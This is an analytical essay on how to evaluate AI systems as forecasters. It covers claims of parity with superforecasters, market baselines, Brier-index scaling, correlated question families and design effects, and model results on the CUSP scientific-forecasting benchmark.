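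Market prices are a poor reference for very unlikely events. Suppose the true probability of an event within a year is 0.5%, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 3 cents. A trader who bets against the event pays 97 cents for a 99.5% chance of $1, an expected return of 2.6%. If a savings account pays 4%, traders have no financial reason to correct the price. A model could then beat the market's forecasts just by copying its prices and lowering the small ones.

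Small gains over a reference can also be more impressive than they look. In a sports example from Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, adding teams' win-loss records to a model that used only which team was at home improved its predictions by 0.8 percentage points. A prediction market did another 0.4 points better, which is half as much as the model gained from information about how good the teams were.

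### The claim of parity with superforecasters

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, it reported a p-value for each leading system, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

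A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart. On market questions, there was only enough data to detect a large difference. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and that the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better (0.0016 to 0.0354). If the errors in these estimates are independent, the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters would have to be about 0.025 to reach two standard errors, which is larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

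The institute acknowledges that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warns that models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up figures and working out base rates. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only these questions. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events, so they are closer to what a benchmark on AI policy needs.

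Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the institute itself says that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The objection has also become stronger as skilled forecasters have started using AI in their research.

Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss questions and revise their answers. This objection is weaker, because the reference is the median of 39 people's forecasts, which already benefits from combining them. Discussion might have improved the human forecasts further, but ForecastBench didn't test this. A reader of the announcement by Bastani and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with a crowd's median is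 unfair to the model. Cassi's system combines several models, so comparing it with a group of people seems reasonable.

The company's criticism of the questions is more relevant here. Its examples of market questions are whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Parity on questions like these doesn't show that a model can forecast an AI law or a security incident.

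Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions as evidence that people still forecast better than AI. An AI system matched the market, but its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. If the market-implied chance was 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.0064. This is weak evidence of a lasting advantage because it is one success, picked by the company that made the forecast.

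The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it had published no results by 4 December. The new forecasts will also go out of date, so benchmark organisers should ask people a random sample of the current questions in every round.

### New human forecasts every season

FutureEval collects new human forecasts for each comparison. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 scored questions in the bot tournament. Metaculus chose the ten bots with the best results on the other questions, then combined the forecasts within each group, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Choosing the bots on separate questions prevented luck on the 99 shared questions from affecting the selection.

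Metaculus compares the bot team with the professional team by the difference in their logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, such as 49% instead of 60%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) updates the series.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
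|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 (calculated from the p-value) |

The summer p-value of 0.935 is for the hypothesis that the teams were equally good. The score is the closest to zero so far, but the interval is wider than in spring, so a moderate lead for either side remains possible. The change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The large improvement came between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, and Metaculus published no comparison with professionals in between.

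In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time if the questions were independent and each team was equally likely to win each one. The bots almost closed the gap in average score because many of their wins were by larger margins. They scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 3.47 on numeric ones, but only 21 questions were numeric.

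Individual professionals also did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, so the finding of parity applies only to a selected team of bots rather than to AI forecasters in general.

These results resolve much of Good Judgment's objection about old human forecasts. In July the company cited Metaculus's statement that professionals had led every quarterly contest by a large margin, but Metaculus did not publish the much closer spring result until September. AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and machines. They came first, second and fifth in the season that ended on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*,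 whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

### Adjusting for difficulty

FutureEval's teams answer the same questions, but ForecastBench has to compare people and models that answered different ones. For market questions on its Tournament leaderboard, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market gives an event a 70% chance, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market, and zero means they did equally well.

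Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from forecasters who answered more than one set. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on an old set and a new system scores 0.15 on a new set. Another model scored 0.12 on the old set and 0.20 on the new one, so the new set seems 0.08 harder. The new system's 0.15 is then equivalent to 0.07 on the old set, which would put it ahead of the superforecasters. ForecastBench's statistical model makes many such comparisons at once.

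The example assumes that the connecting model was equally skilled on both sets. Because a model's knowledge goes out of date, the organisers stop using it to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. Any model tested in July 2024 was therefore no longer used by July 2025. A model still used in July 2026 must have a cutoff after July 2025, so the two can't have been used on the same questions. At least one other model has to connect them, and each connection adds error.

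Subtracting the market's score can also distort comparisons if the market is easier to beat on some questions than on others. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score was higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067. Forecasters' adjusted scores therefore tend to be better on questions where the market did badly.

This might make the superforecasters look better than they are. The market's mean Brier score was 0.100 on the 57 market questions used to score the superforecasters, compared with 0.077 on all market questions. At the average rate, harder questions would account for about 0.008 of the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the market. Dominus grouped questions by how close the price was to 50%, looked only at the strongest forecasters, and estimated an effect of 0.0006 in the opposite direction. But that method doesn't adjust for whether the market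 happened to be wrong unusually often on the 57 questions, so the size of the distortion is uncertain.

### Copying the market price

A forecaster who copied the market price used for scoring would have an adjusted score of exactly zero. Dominus tested the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions and found that 442 did reliably worse than that price and none did reliably better. Because some entries will seem to beat the market by luck in so many tests, Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of all findings on average.

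ForecastBench scores entries against the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. The newer price is a slightly harder standard, with a mean Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. Entrants could have copied the newer price only by looking it up themselves. Copying the price in the prompt would have done at least as well as 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%), though this count doesn't allow for luck.

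Cassi and the superforecasters come closest to convincingly beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before correction for multiple tests. Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction because others had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. But the institute singled out Cassi because it was top of the leaderboard, largely on the same data. If 20 systems were equally skilled and had independent errors as large as Cassi's, the luckiest would on average score about 0.017 better than its skill warranted. Real systems share some of their errors, which would make the effect smaller.

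ForecastBench runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Without the price, their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5, only slightly better than always answering 50%. With the price, it was 68.1. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to the price typically made the forecasts less accurate.

The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". Organisers who hide the price from models should therefore hide it from people too. If they also run a test with prices, the leaderboard should include the score for copying the market price, as Dominus recommends.

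The code link in a mirrored copy of Dominus's post is blank, so readers can't use it to rerun the tests. But ForecastBench's data and scoring code are public, and the index calculations are simple enough to check by hand.

### Why the index can fall when forecasts don't change

To convert an adjusted score into a Brier Index, ForecastBench first adds back the market's mean Brier score on all resolved market questions. If the adjusted score is d and the market's mean is C, then

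Index = 100 × (1 − √(d + C)).

The superforecasters' adjusted score stays at about −0.0173 because their forecasts and the market's errors on those questions are fixed, but C changes as new questions resolve. The figures below, calculated from those Dominus gives, show the effect.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's mean Brier score, C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Index for copying the scoring price | 76.3 | 72.3 |
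| Index for the superforecasters (−0.0173) | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for an adjusted score of −0.0220, Cassi's in August | 81.5 | 76.6 |

The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points although nobody changed a forecast. The market's forecasts were less accurate on the newly resolved questions, which lowered everyone's index.

The change also hid most of AI's progress. The best AI score on market questions rose only 0.8 points, from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August. On April's scale, Cassi's 76.6 would have been 81.5, a rise of 5.7 points. Rankings on a single date aren't affected, because every entry has the same C. For comparisons over time, organisers should publish the adjusted Brier score, or keep C fixed and recalculate old results if they do change it.

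### How well people forecast AI

Superforecasters are a high standard for comparison on many topics, but their record on AI is poor. The 2022 tournament included questions about four tests of AI ability. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
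| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A model could beat both groups on these questions and still underestimate how fast AI will progress. The four results aren't independent, though, because general improvements in language models helped with all of them. They are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

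The experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but this may just be because they were more optimistic about technology. They were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected. For example, the median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

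Later forecasts of AI's progress at forecasting also seem too slow. In February 2026 the institute published the fifth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months after the survey came out, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters.

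These forecasts may prove less wrong than they seem, because parity falls short of a clear win. Many respondents also doubted that beating the score would mean much, and one noted that some AI system would eventually beat it by chance, given enough attempts. The superforecasters' median was the earliest, although in 2022 they had expected slower AI progress than the experts did. One possible reason is that superforecasters were the specialists on this question.

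More recent comparisons suggest that the direction of the error differs between groups of forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

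*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, made a similar error. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a change they expected to take a year would take 16 months. They were grading their own predictions, but they had little incentive to exaggerate the error.

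The right trend to compare the models with also depends on the kind of question. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that trends in test results greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results implied. If Naam is right, forecasters could be too pessimistic about test scores and too optimistic about AI's use at work. Test-score trends would then be a poor reference for questions about research or employment, which should be compared with trends in research or employment data.

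### Which references to use

No single reference suits every question, so organisers should choose a main one for each kind of question before they see any results. Otherwise, they could emphasise whichever reference their preferred model beats.

| Kind of question | Main reference | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores, spending and other regular data | Trend extrapolation with a margin of error | Expert and superforecaster medians |
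| AI laws, model releases and incidents | Expert and superforecaster medians, shown separately | Market price, and a base rate if similar cases exist |
| Low-probability events | Base rate from earlier data | Human medians on a sample of questions |
| Conditional questions | A human panel's P(B\|A) | The panel's P(B) without the condition |

For data series, beating people is weak evidence of a model's skill if the model loses to the trend, because people have forecast AI so badly. Laws and incidents have no smooth trend to extend, so human judgement is the more useful comparison. The two panels should stay separate because their errors can differ, as the 2022 results show. The expert panel should include people who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress, and shouldn't consist mainly of AI company employees.

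For low-probability events, people can't answer enough questions for a reliable comparison of scores. A panel of 20 people who each spent 15 minutes on every question would need 7,500 hours in total to answer 1,500 questions. A computer can apply a base rate to all of them with very little computation. The panel could answer 100 of the questions in 500 hours. A hundred questions are too few to rank people and models by accuracy, but the answers would show where their probabilities differ by a factor of ten, and someone should check the reasoning on those questions.

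Few conditional questions have a market price, but comparing a model with a panel's overall and conditional forecasts can show how well the model uses the condition. Suppose the panel puts the chance of a break-in at 24% overall and at 50% if a laboratory pauses training, while the model's conditional forecast is 40%. The laboratory pauses and a break-in follows. The model's Brier score is 0.36, compared with 0.58 for the panel's overall forecast and 0.25 for its conditional one. If the averages over many questions followed the same pattern, the model would be making some use of the conditions, but less than the panel does.

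## Sizing the question set and reporting the results

A thousand questions about AI can provide far less evidence than a thousand independent questions would, because one event may settle many of them. If a leading laboratory paused training for six months, that could decide questions about its next release, its test scores, its spending on chips and its rivals' lead. One good guess would then let a model that happened to predict the pause score well on all of them.

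Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* gives an example from 2024, when the platform asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a certain strain of mpox by the end of the year. Most answers would be yes if the virus spread and no if it did not, so the 15 questions were worth more than one independent question but far fewer than 15.

### The design effect

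A question family is a group of questions likely to resolve together because they depend on the same development. Suppose a benchmark has n questions in families of m, and the scores of two questions in the same family have a correlation of r. If single scores have a variance of σ², the variance of the average is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of questions, which is the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average. With 400 questions in families of 20 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the effective number of questions is about 60.

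Adding questions to a family soon adds little information. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many correlated samples there are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of observations needed for a chosen effective number. With r = 0.3, four questions about one development count as about two independent questions, 21 count as three, and no number of questions is enough to count as four. The same 400 questions in 100 families of four would count as about 211 independent questions.

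One oversized family can greatly reduce a benchmark's effective sample size. Suppose 19 families have ten questions each and the twentieth has 210. The average family has 20 questions, but m in the formula has to be the family size averaged over questions, which is 115. The design effect is then 35, and the 400 questions give about as much information as 11 independent ones.

Even a tiny correlation matters if it affects every question, as the general pace of AI progress may. If all pairs of questions in a set of 1,000 have a correlation of just 0.01, the design effect is about 11, and the set gives only as much information as about 91 independent questions. Sorting questions into families can't correct for this, because the correlation also links questions in different families.

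When answers depend on a shared cause, gambling on that cause can also beat honest forecasting. Paleka and colleagues imagine a series of yes-or-no questions that depend on a hidden coin toss. Each has a two-thirds chance of a yes after heads and a one-third chance after tails. An honest forecaster who can't see the coin says 50% every time and gets a logarithmic score of 0.69, where lower is better. One who bets on heads and always says 67% expects 0.64 if the coin lands heads and 0.87 if it lands tails. The bet is worse on average, but if one forecaster bets on each side and there are enough questions, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster, even though the correlation between any two answers is only 0.11.

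Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. Each period needs its own forecast dates as well as its own resolution dates, so that a given surprise is unknown at the time of forecasting in only one period.

### Measuring the dependence

To compare two models, organisers should analyse the difference between their scores on each question. This cancels much of the noise, since models tend to find the same questions hard. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. If two models' scores had that correlation and were equally variable, the standard error of their average difference would be about half what it would be if each model answered a separate set of questions.

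*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for a standard error that allows for families. The formula subtracts the average difference from each question's difference, adds up the results within each family, and squares each family's total. It then adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. In this small example, the differences are model A's Brier score minus model B's, and their average is 0.01.

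| Family | Differences | Family total after subtracting 0.01 from each |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pause | 0.10, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Federal law | −0.02, 0.00, 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Export rules | 0.03, 0.01, −0.04 | −0.03 |
| New mathematics test | −0.05, −0.06, −0.07 | −0.21 |

The squares add up to 0.1188, so the clustered standard error is √0.1188/12 = 0.0287. Treating each of the 12 questions as its own family gives 0.0175. The design effect is the square of the ratio between the two, (0.0287/0.0175)² = 2.7. Rearranging the formula for the design effect gives r = (2.7 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.85. This r is the relevant one for comparing the two models, and it can differ from the correlation between the outcomes. For example, if both models gave the same forecasts about a pause, the pause couldn't affect their ranking.

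The other method is to resample whole families. A program randomly draws as many families as the original set contains, with replacement, and recalculates the result. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful when there is no easy formula for the interval, as with the Brier Index. Organisers have to say what they resampled. Merrill and colleagues, for example, resampled models and kept the questions fixed, so their intervals show whether a result depends on the choice of models but not whether it would hold on other questions.

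Both methods need many families. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) obtained narrow intervals by resampling five clusters and cautioned against taking them as evidence of a large effective sample. One Metaculus bot had only five questions' worth of scores. Resampling gave an interval from −4 to 10, while a t-test, which allows for small samples, gave −115 to 130. The 0.0287 above comes from only four families, so it does little more than illustrate the arithmetic.

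Organisers can't safely borrow r from another benchmark.

- *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, has 200 groups of six comparisons. Resampling groups widened its intervals by 11% to 27%, which implies an r of roughly 0.05 to 0.12.
- Miller reports that standard errors on a mathematics test, with each of 250 problems in ten languages, were 1.88 times as large after clustering. That implies about 0.28.
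- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, measured about 0.9. With around 45 questions per rule, its thousands of questions were worth about 130, and its three leading models were statistically inseparable.

None of these tests is about forecasting. Estimates of r from past outcomes may also be too low, because those outcomes can't show dependence on an event that hasn't happened. For example, if no laboratory pauses, 20 questions that a pause would have settled may look unrelated. Organisers can check for this by rescoring the models as if the pause had happened and seeing how much the ranking changes.

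Clustering corrects the confidence interval, but a large family of related questions still makes up a large share of the score. Metaculus therefore gives each question in a group of N related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three questions count as 1.5 in total and 20 count as 4.2. The design effect with r = 0.3 would count the 20 as 3.0. On an interim leaderboard, weighting moved one bot from 13th to 6th, largely because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, and moved another from 18th to 36th. Metaculus acknowledges that it chose the formula by judgement rather than estimating it from data, but the formula is easy to announce in advance.

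### A plan for the first year

Even when questions are independent, it takes many of them to tell forecasters apart. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated a perfect forecaster and several noisy ones. With 100 independent questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. A forecaster whose probabilities were wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. A benchmark whose 400 correlated questions give only as much information as 60 independent ones has much the same problem.

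The smallest difference that a benchmark has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is about

2.8 × (standard deviation of the differences)/√(effective number of questions).

The plan below has two rounds, in January and July, and every question resolves before the next round or the end of the year. **All its figures are illustrative.** It assumes r is 0.3 throughout, and that the difference between two models' Brier scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.10 for ordinary AI questions and 0.15 for conditional ones, where models probably disagree more. For comparison, the interval Dominus calculated for the superforecasters against the market implies a standard deviation of about 0.065.

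| | Ordinary AI questions | Low-probability questions | Conditional questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Families | 100 of four | 250 of four | 100 conditions, three outcomes each |
| Time to resolution | 1 to 6 months | 6 months | 3 months for the condition, 3 more for the outcome |
| Expected conditions met | Not applicable | Not applicable | 25 |
| Scored forecasts | 400 | 1,000 | 75 of P(B\|A), 225 of P(B\|not A) |
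| Expected events | 160 | 15 | 30 among the 75 |
| Effective number of questions | 211 | 526 | 47 for P(B\|A) |
| Forecasts per model | 2,400 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Smallest detectable difference | 0.019 in Brier score between two models | A threefold underestimate of the number of events | 0.061 in Brier score on P(B\|A) between two models |

The forecast counts assume that each model makes every forecast three times without search and three times with it. A conditional question needs P(B|A), P(B|not A) and P(B), and each condition needs one P(A). The total is 14,400 forecasts per model, half of them with search. GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast in Forecast-Dojo, and at that rate the forecasts with search would cost about $42,000. Making each forecast once instead of three times would cut this to about $14,000. A small trial would show whether the answers vary enough between repeats to justify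 the extra cost.

This plan is better at finding serious weaknesses than at ranking similar models. On ordinary AI questions, it can't reliably detect a year's progress by the best models, which Bastani and colleagues estimate at about 0.016. Halving the detectable difference would require four times as many families.

The low-probability questions would probably expose a model whose forecasts add up to five events when the true expectation is 15. If the events were independent, the questions would probably also expose a model whose forecasts add up to about seven. An r of 0.3 here means that once one event in a family happens, each of the others has about a 31% chance. This calculation puts an effective number into a formula for counts, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions is only a first-order shortcut. Organisers should simulate the families before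 relying on the result.

Conditional questions are the weakest part of the question set because so many branches are cancelled. Adding conditions helps more than adding outcomes to each condition. Doubling the number of conditions would add 300 questions and raise the effective number from 47 to 94, while going from three outcomes per condition to ten would add 700 questions and raise it only to 68.

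Small families also reduce the effect of a wrong guess about r. If r turned out to be 0.6, the detectable difference on ordinary AI questions would rise from 0.019 to 0.023. With the same 400 questions in families of 20, it would rise from 0.036 to 0.049.

### What to publish

Each kind of question needs its own score, reported with an interval and the numbers of questions and families, as Miller recommends. An entry might read: "Model A minus model B, ordinary AI questions: −0.020 (95% interval −0.034 to −0.006), 400 questions in 100 families." Miller also suggests publishing the correlation between the two models' scores.

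For low-probability questions, the table of expected and observed events in each band should also give the number of families the events came from. Fifteen events from 14 families are much stronger evidence than 15 events from four.

A report should give a measure of discrimination alongside these counts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 candidates. A forecaster who gives each candidate 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is much more useful, but it looks miscalibrated because 20% of the candidates given a 10% chance won. All 100 questions also belong to a single family, so this result is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

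Organisers should report two cancellation rates. One is the share of conditional forecasts cancelled because the condition wasn't met, which would be 75% for P(B|A) in this plan. The other is the share of questions annulled because nobody could resolve them fairly. The first rate is normally high when the conditions are unlikely, but a high second rate means the questions are bad.

The rules have to be public before anyone collects a forecast. Metaculus warns that once results are known, it is usually possible to find a scoring method that supports the outcome you prefer. The published rules should cover:

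- the family of each question, and what happens if a question belongs to two
- the weights, the main score and the main reference for each kind of question
- any floor on probabilities, and the treatment of missing answers
- the grounds for annulling a question, and who decides
- the comparisons the organisers will test, and the date on which they will stop and report.

The list of comparisons matters because testing every pair of models produces false positives. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still show nine or ten significant differences on average. Organisers can limit the main tests to a few pairs or correct for the number of tests, as Dominus did for 527 ForecastBench entries. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that calculates paired and clustered intervals and corrects for multiple tests.

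### The case for a single number

A single overall score is useful to funders and journalists, who want to know which model is best. If the organisers don't combine the scores, someone else will, perhaps with weights that favour a particular company. Fixing the formula in advance also stops developers from advertising whichever of several scores makes them look best. Epoch AI presents ForecastBench results on one scale from 0 to 100%, which is much easier to follow over time than a table of intervals.

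But the overall score can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events, which is what policymakers most need to know. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the even-odds questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, ranks higher with an average of about 0.10, because lower Brier scores are better.

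Giving each kind of question equal weight doesn't solve the problem. In the plan above, differences on rare events would be too small to affect the total, while the 75 scored forecasts of P(B|A) would contribute about 90% of the total's random error. Differences between models' totals would therefore mostly reflect luck with 25 conditions. ForecastBench has a milder version of this problem, since the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much towards their overall score as their 521 dataset questions.

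A total score can also measure something different when the mix of questions changes. In April 2026, Good Judgment complained that people were citing ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard as evidence that models had matched superforecasters. That leaderboard leaves out market questions, and superforecasters still ranked first overall on the tournament leaderboard.

The arguments against a total score seem stronger for this kind of benchmark, at least until it has several years of data. Organisers who need a headline score can use the one for ordinary AI questions, label it as such, and report the results for low-probability and conditional questions directly below it.

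### Signs that a benchmark is failing

The most useful check is to remove one family of related questions at a time and recalculate the ranking. If the leader changes when the questions about a single pause or breakthrough are removed, the benchmark has mainly measured who guessed that event correctly. Organisers should also look at the leaders' forecasts. If the top five models all gave extreme probabilities on the same side of one development, they may have won by being overconfident and lucky.

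Other warning signs take longer to appear:

- The ranking in July bears little relation to the ranking in January, although the models haven't changed.
- Reasonable changes to the weights or the families move models by many places.
- The organisers annul questions or redefine families after seeing who benefits.
- Almost every interval includes zero, but announcements still name a winner.
- After two years, no event has happened in the lowest band, and people cite the models' good scores there as proof that they can judge small risks.

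## What existing tests show about language models

Researchers have tested models on thousands of questions about scientific research, including AI research. But the evidence on rare events is mostly indirect, and the main result on conditional questions comes from a second-hand account that gives no numbers. Most of the models tested now have successors.

### Forecasting scientific advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. AI accounts for 1,141 of the events, which include widely read papers and new leaderboard records. Some questions ask whether an advance will happen by a given date, which of four methods will achieve it, or when it will become public. Others ask the model to propose its own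 method.

These are the results for events after each model's training cutoff.

| Model | Training cutoff | Will it happen? (chance: 50%) | Which method? (chance: 25%) | Median error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 10 months late |
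| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4 months late |

(The paper's text gives 43.5% as the lowest score in the third column, apparently because two digits changed places.)

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise how an advance will happen but not whether or when it will. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful because the questions came from advances that had already happened.

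One pair of questions concerned drugs that act on an opioid receptor. The first was whether a method would show by December 2025 that certain drugs strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. It resolved yes because a paper had reported this result. The second was an altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen pain relief, and it resolved no. GPT-5.4 got both wrong. It answered no to the first on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date. That reasoning was sensible, but anyone who knew that the question came from a published paper would have had a strong reason to answer yes.

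Always answering no is right on 57% of the CUSP questions, so 43% resolve yes. Suppose each specific finding really had a 5% chance beforehand, and a forecaster gave each one 5%. The forecaster's mean Brier score would be 0.43 × 0.95² + 0.57 × 0.05² = 0.39, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though the 5% forecasts were correct about how rarely such findings appear.

Wu and colleagues also point out that every model did worse than always answering no. But they had adjusted the models' scores for any bias towards yes or no, and always answering no would presumably score 50% with the same adjustment.

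GPT-5.4 did no better on older events. It correctly answered about 50.3% of the 4,577 yes-or-no questions about events before its cutoff, although its training data could have included the answers. Web searches improved models' answers to such questions, so the answers were available online. The low scores therefore reflect poor recall of narrow results, or awkward questions, at least as much as poor forecasting.

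The late dates have a similar explanation. CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so it leaves out any that a model expected by then but that hadn't happened. Suppose a forecaster considers 100 possible advances and correctly gives each a median waiting time of three years, with a constant risk over time. About 21 will happen within the first year, typically after about six months. Someone who looks only at those 21 will wrongly conclude that the forecaster's dates were two and a half years too late.

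This could also explain why Llama 3.3, the weakest model at recognising methods, predicted dates most accurately. A model that always guesses a date in the near future does well on a set that leaves out all the slow advances. A simple rule that answered every question with the average date of the events after the cutoff did even better. On GPT-5.4's questions, the rule scored 0.857, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.270. But the rule used the average of the correct answers, which no forecaster could have known.

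The results for proposing a method are easier to accept. A language model graded each proposal out of ten on several criteria. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the grade for specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but the grade for similarity to the method that worked rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Different methods can solve the same problem, so a low similarity grade doesn't mean that a proposal was bad. But a detailed technical plan isn't a reliable sign of good forecasting.

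### The AI questions in CUSP

Models were better at dating advances in AI than in other fields. Their average date score was 0.481 for AI and 0.272 for biology, which is what they would have scored if every date had been off by about seven months and 13 months, respectively. They were worse at picking the method for AI advances, getting 53.4% right compared with 63.5% for biology. They were close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen, in AI and in every other field.

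The most useful AI question came from a separate set, the CUSP Time Capsule, whose outcomes were unknown when the models answered. The models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents, would reach 83%, given that it was 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. Because the question included the current record, outdated knowledge of the leaderboard can't explain the error. But this is only one question, and Wu and colleagues chose it as an illustration after the result was known. More results from this set would be much better evidence than the main CUSP scores.

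The study also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 AI advances, using the same evidence from before the cutoff.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the advance would happen | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Which method would achieve it | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Date score (1 is perfect) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

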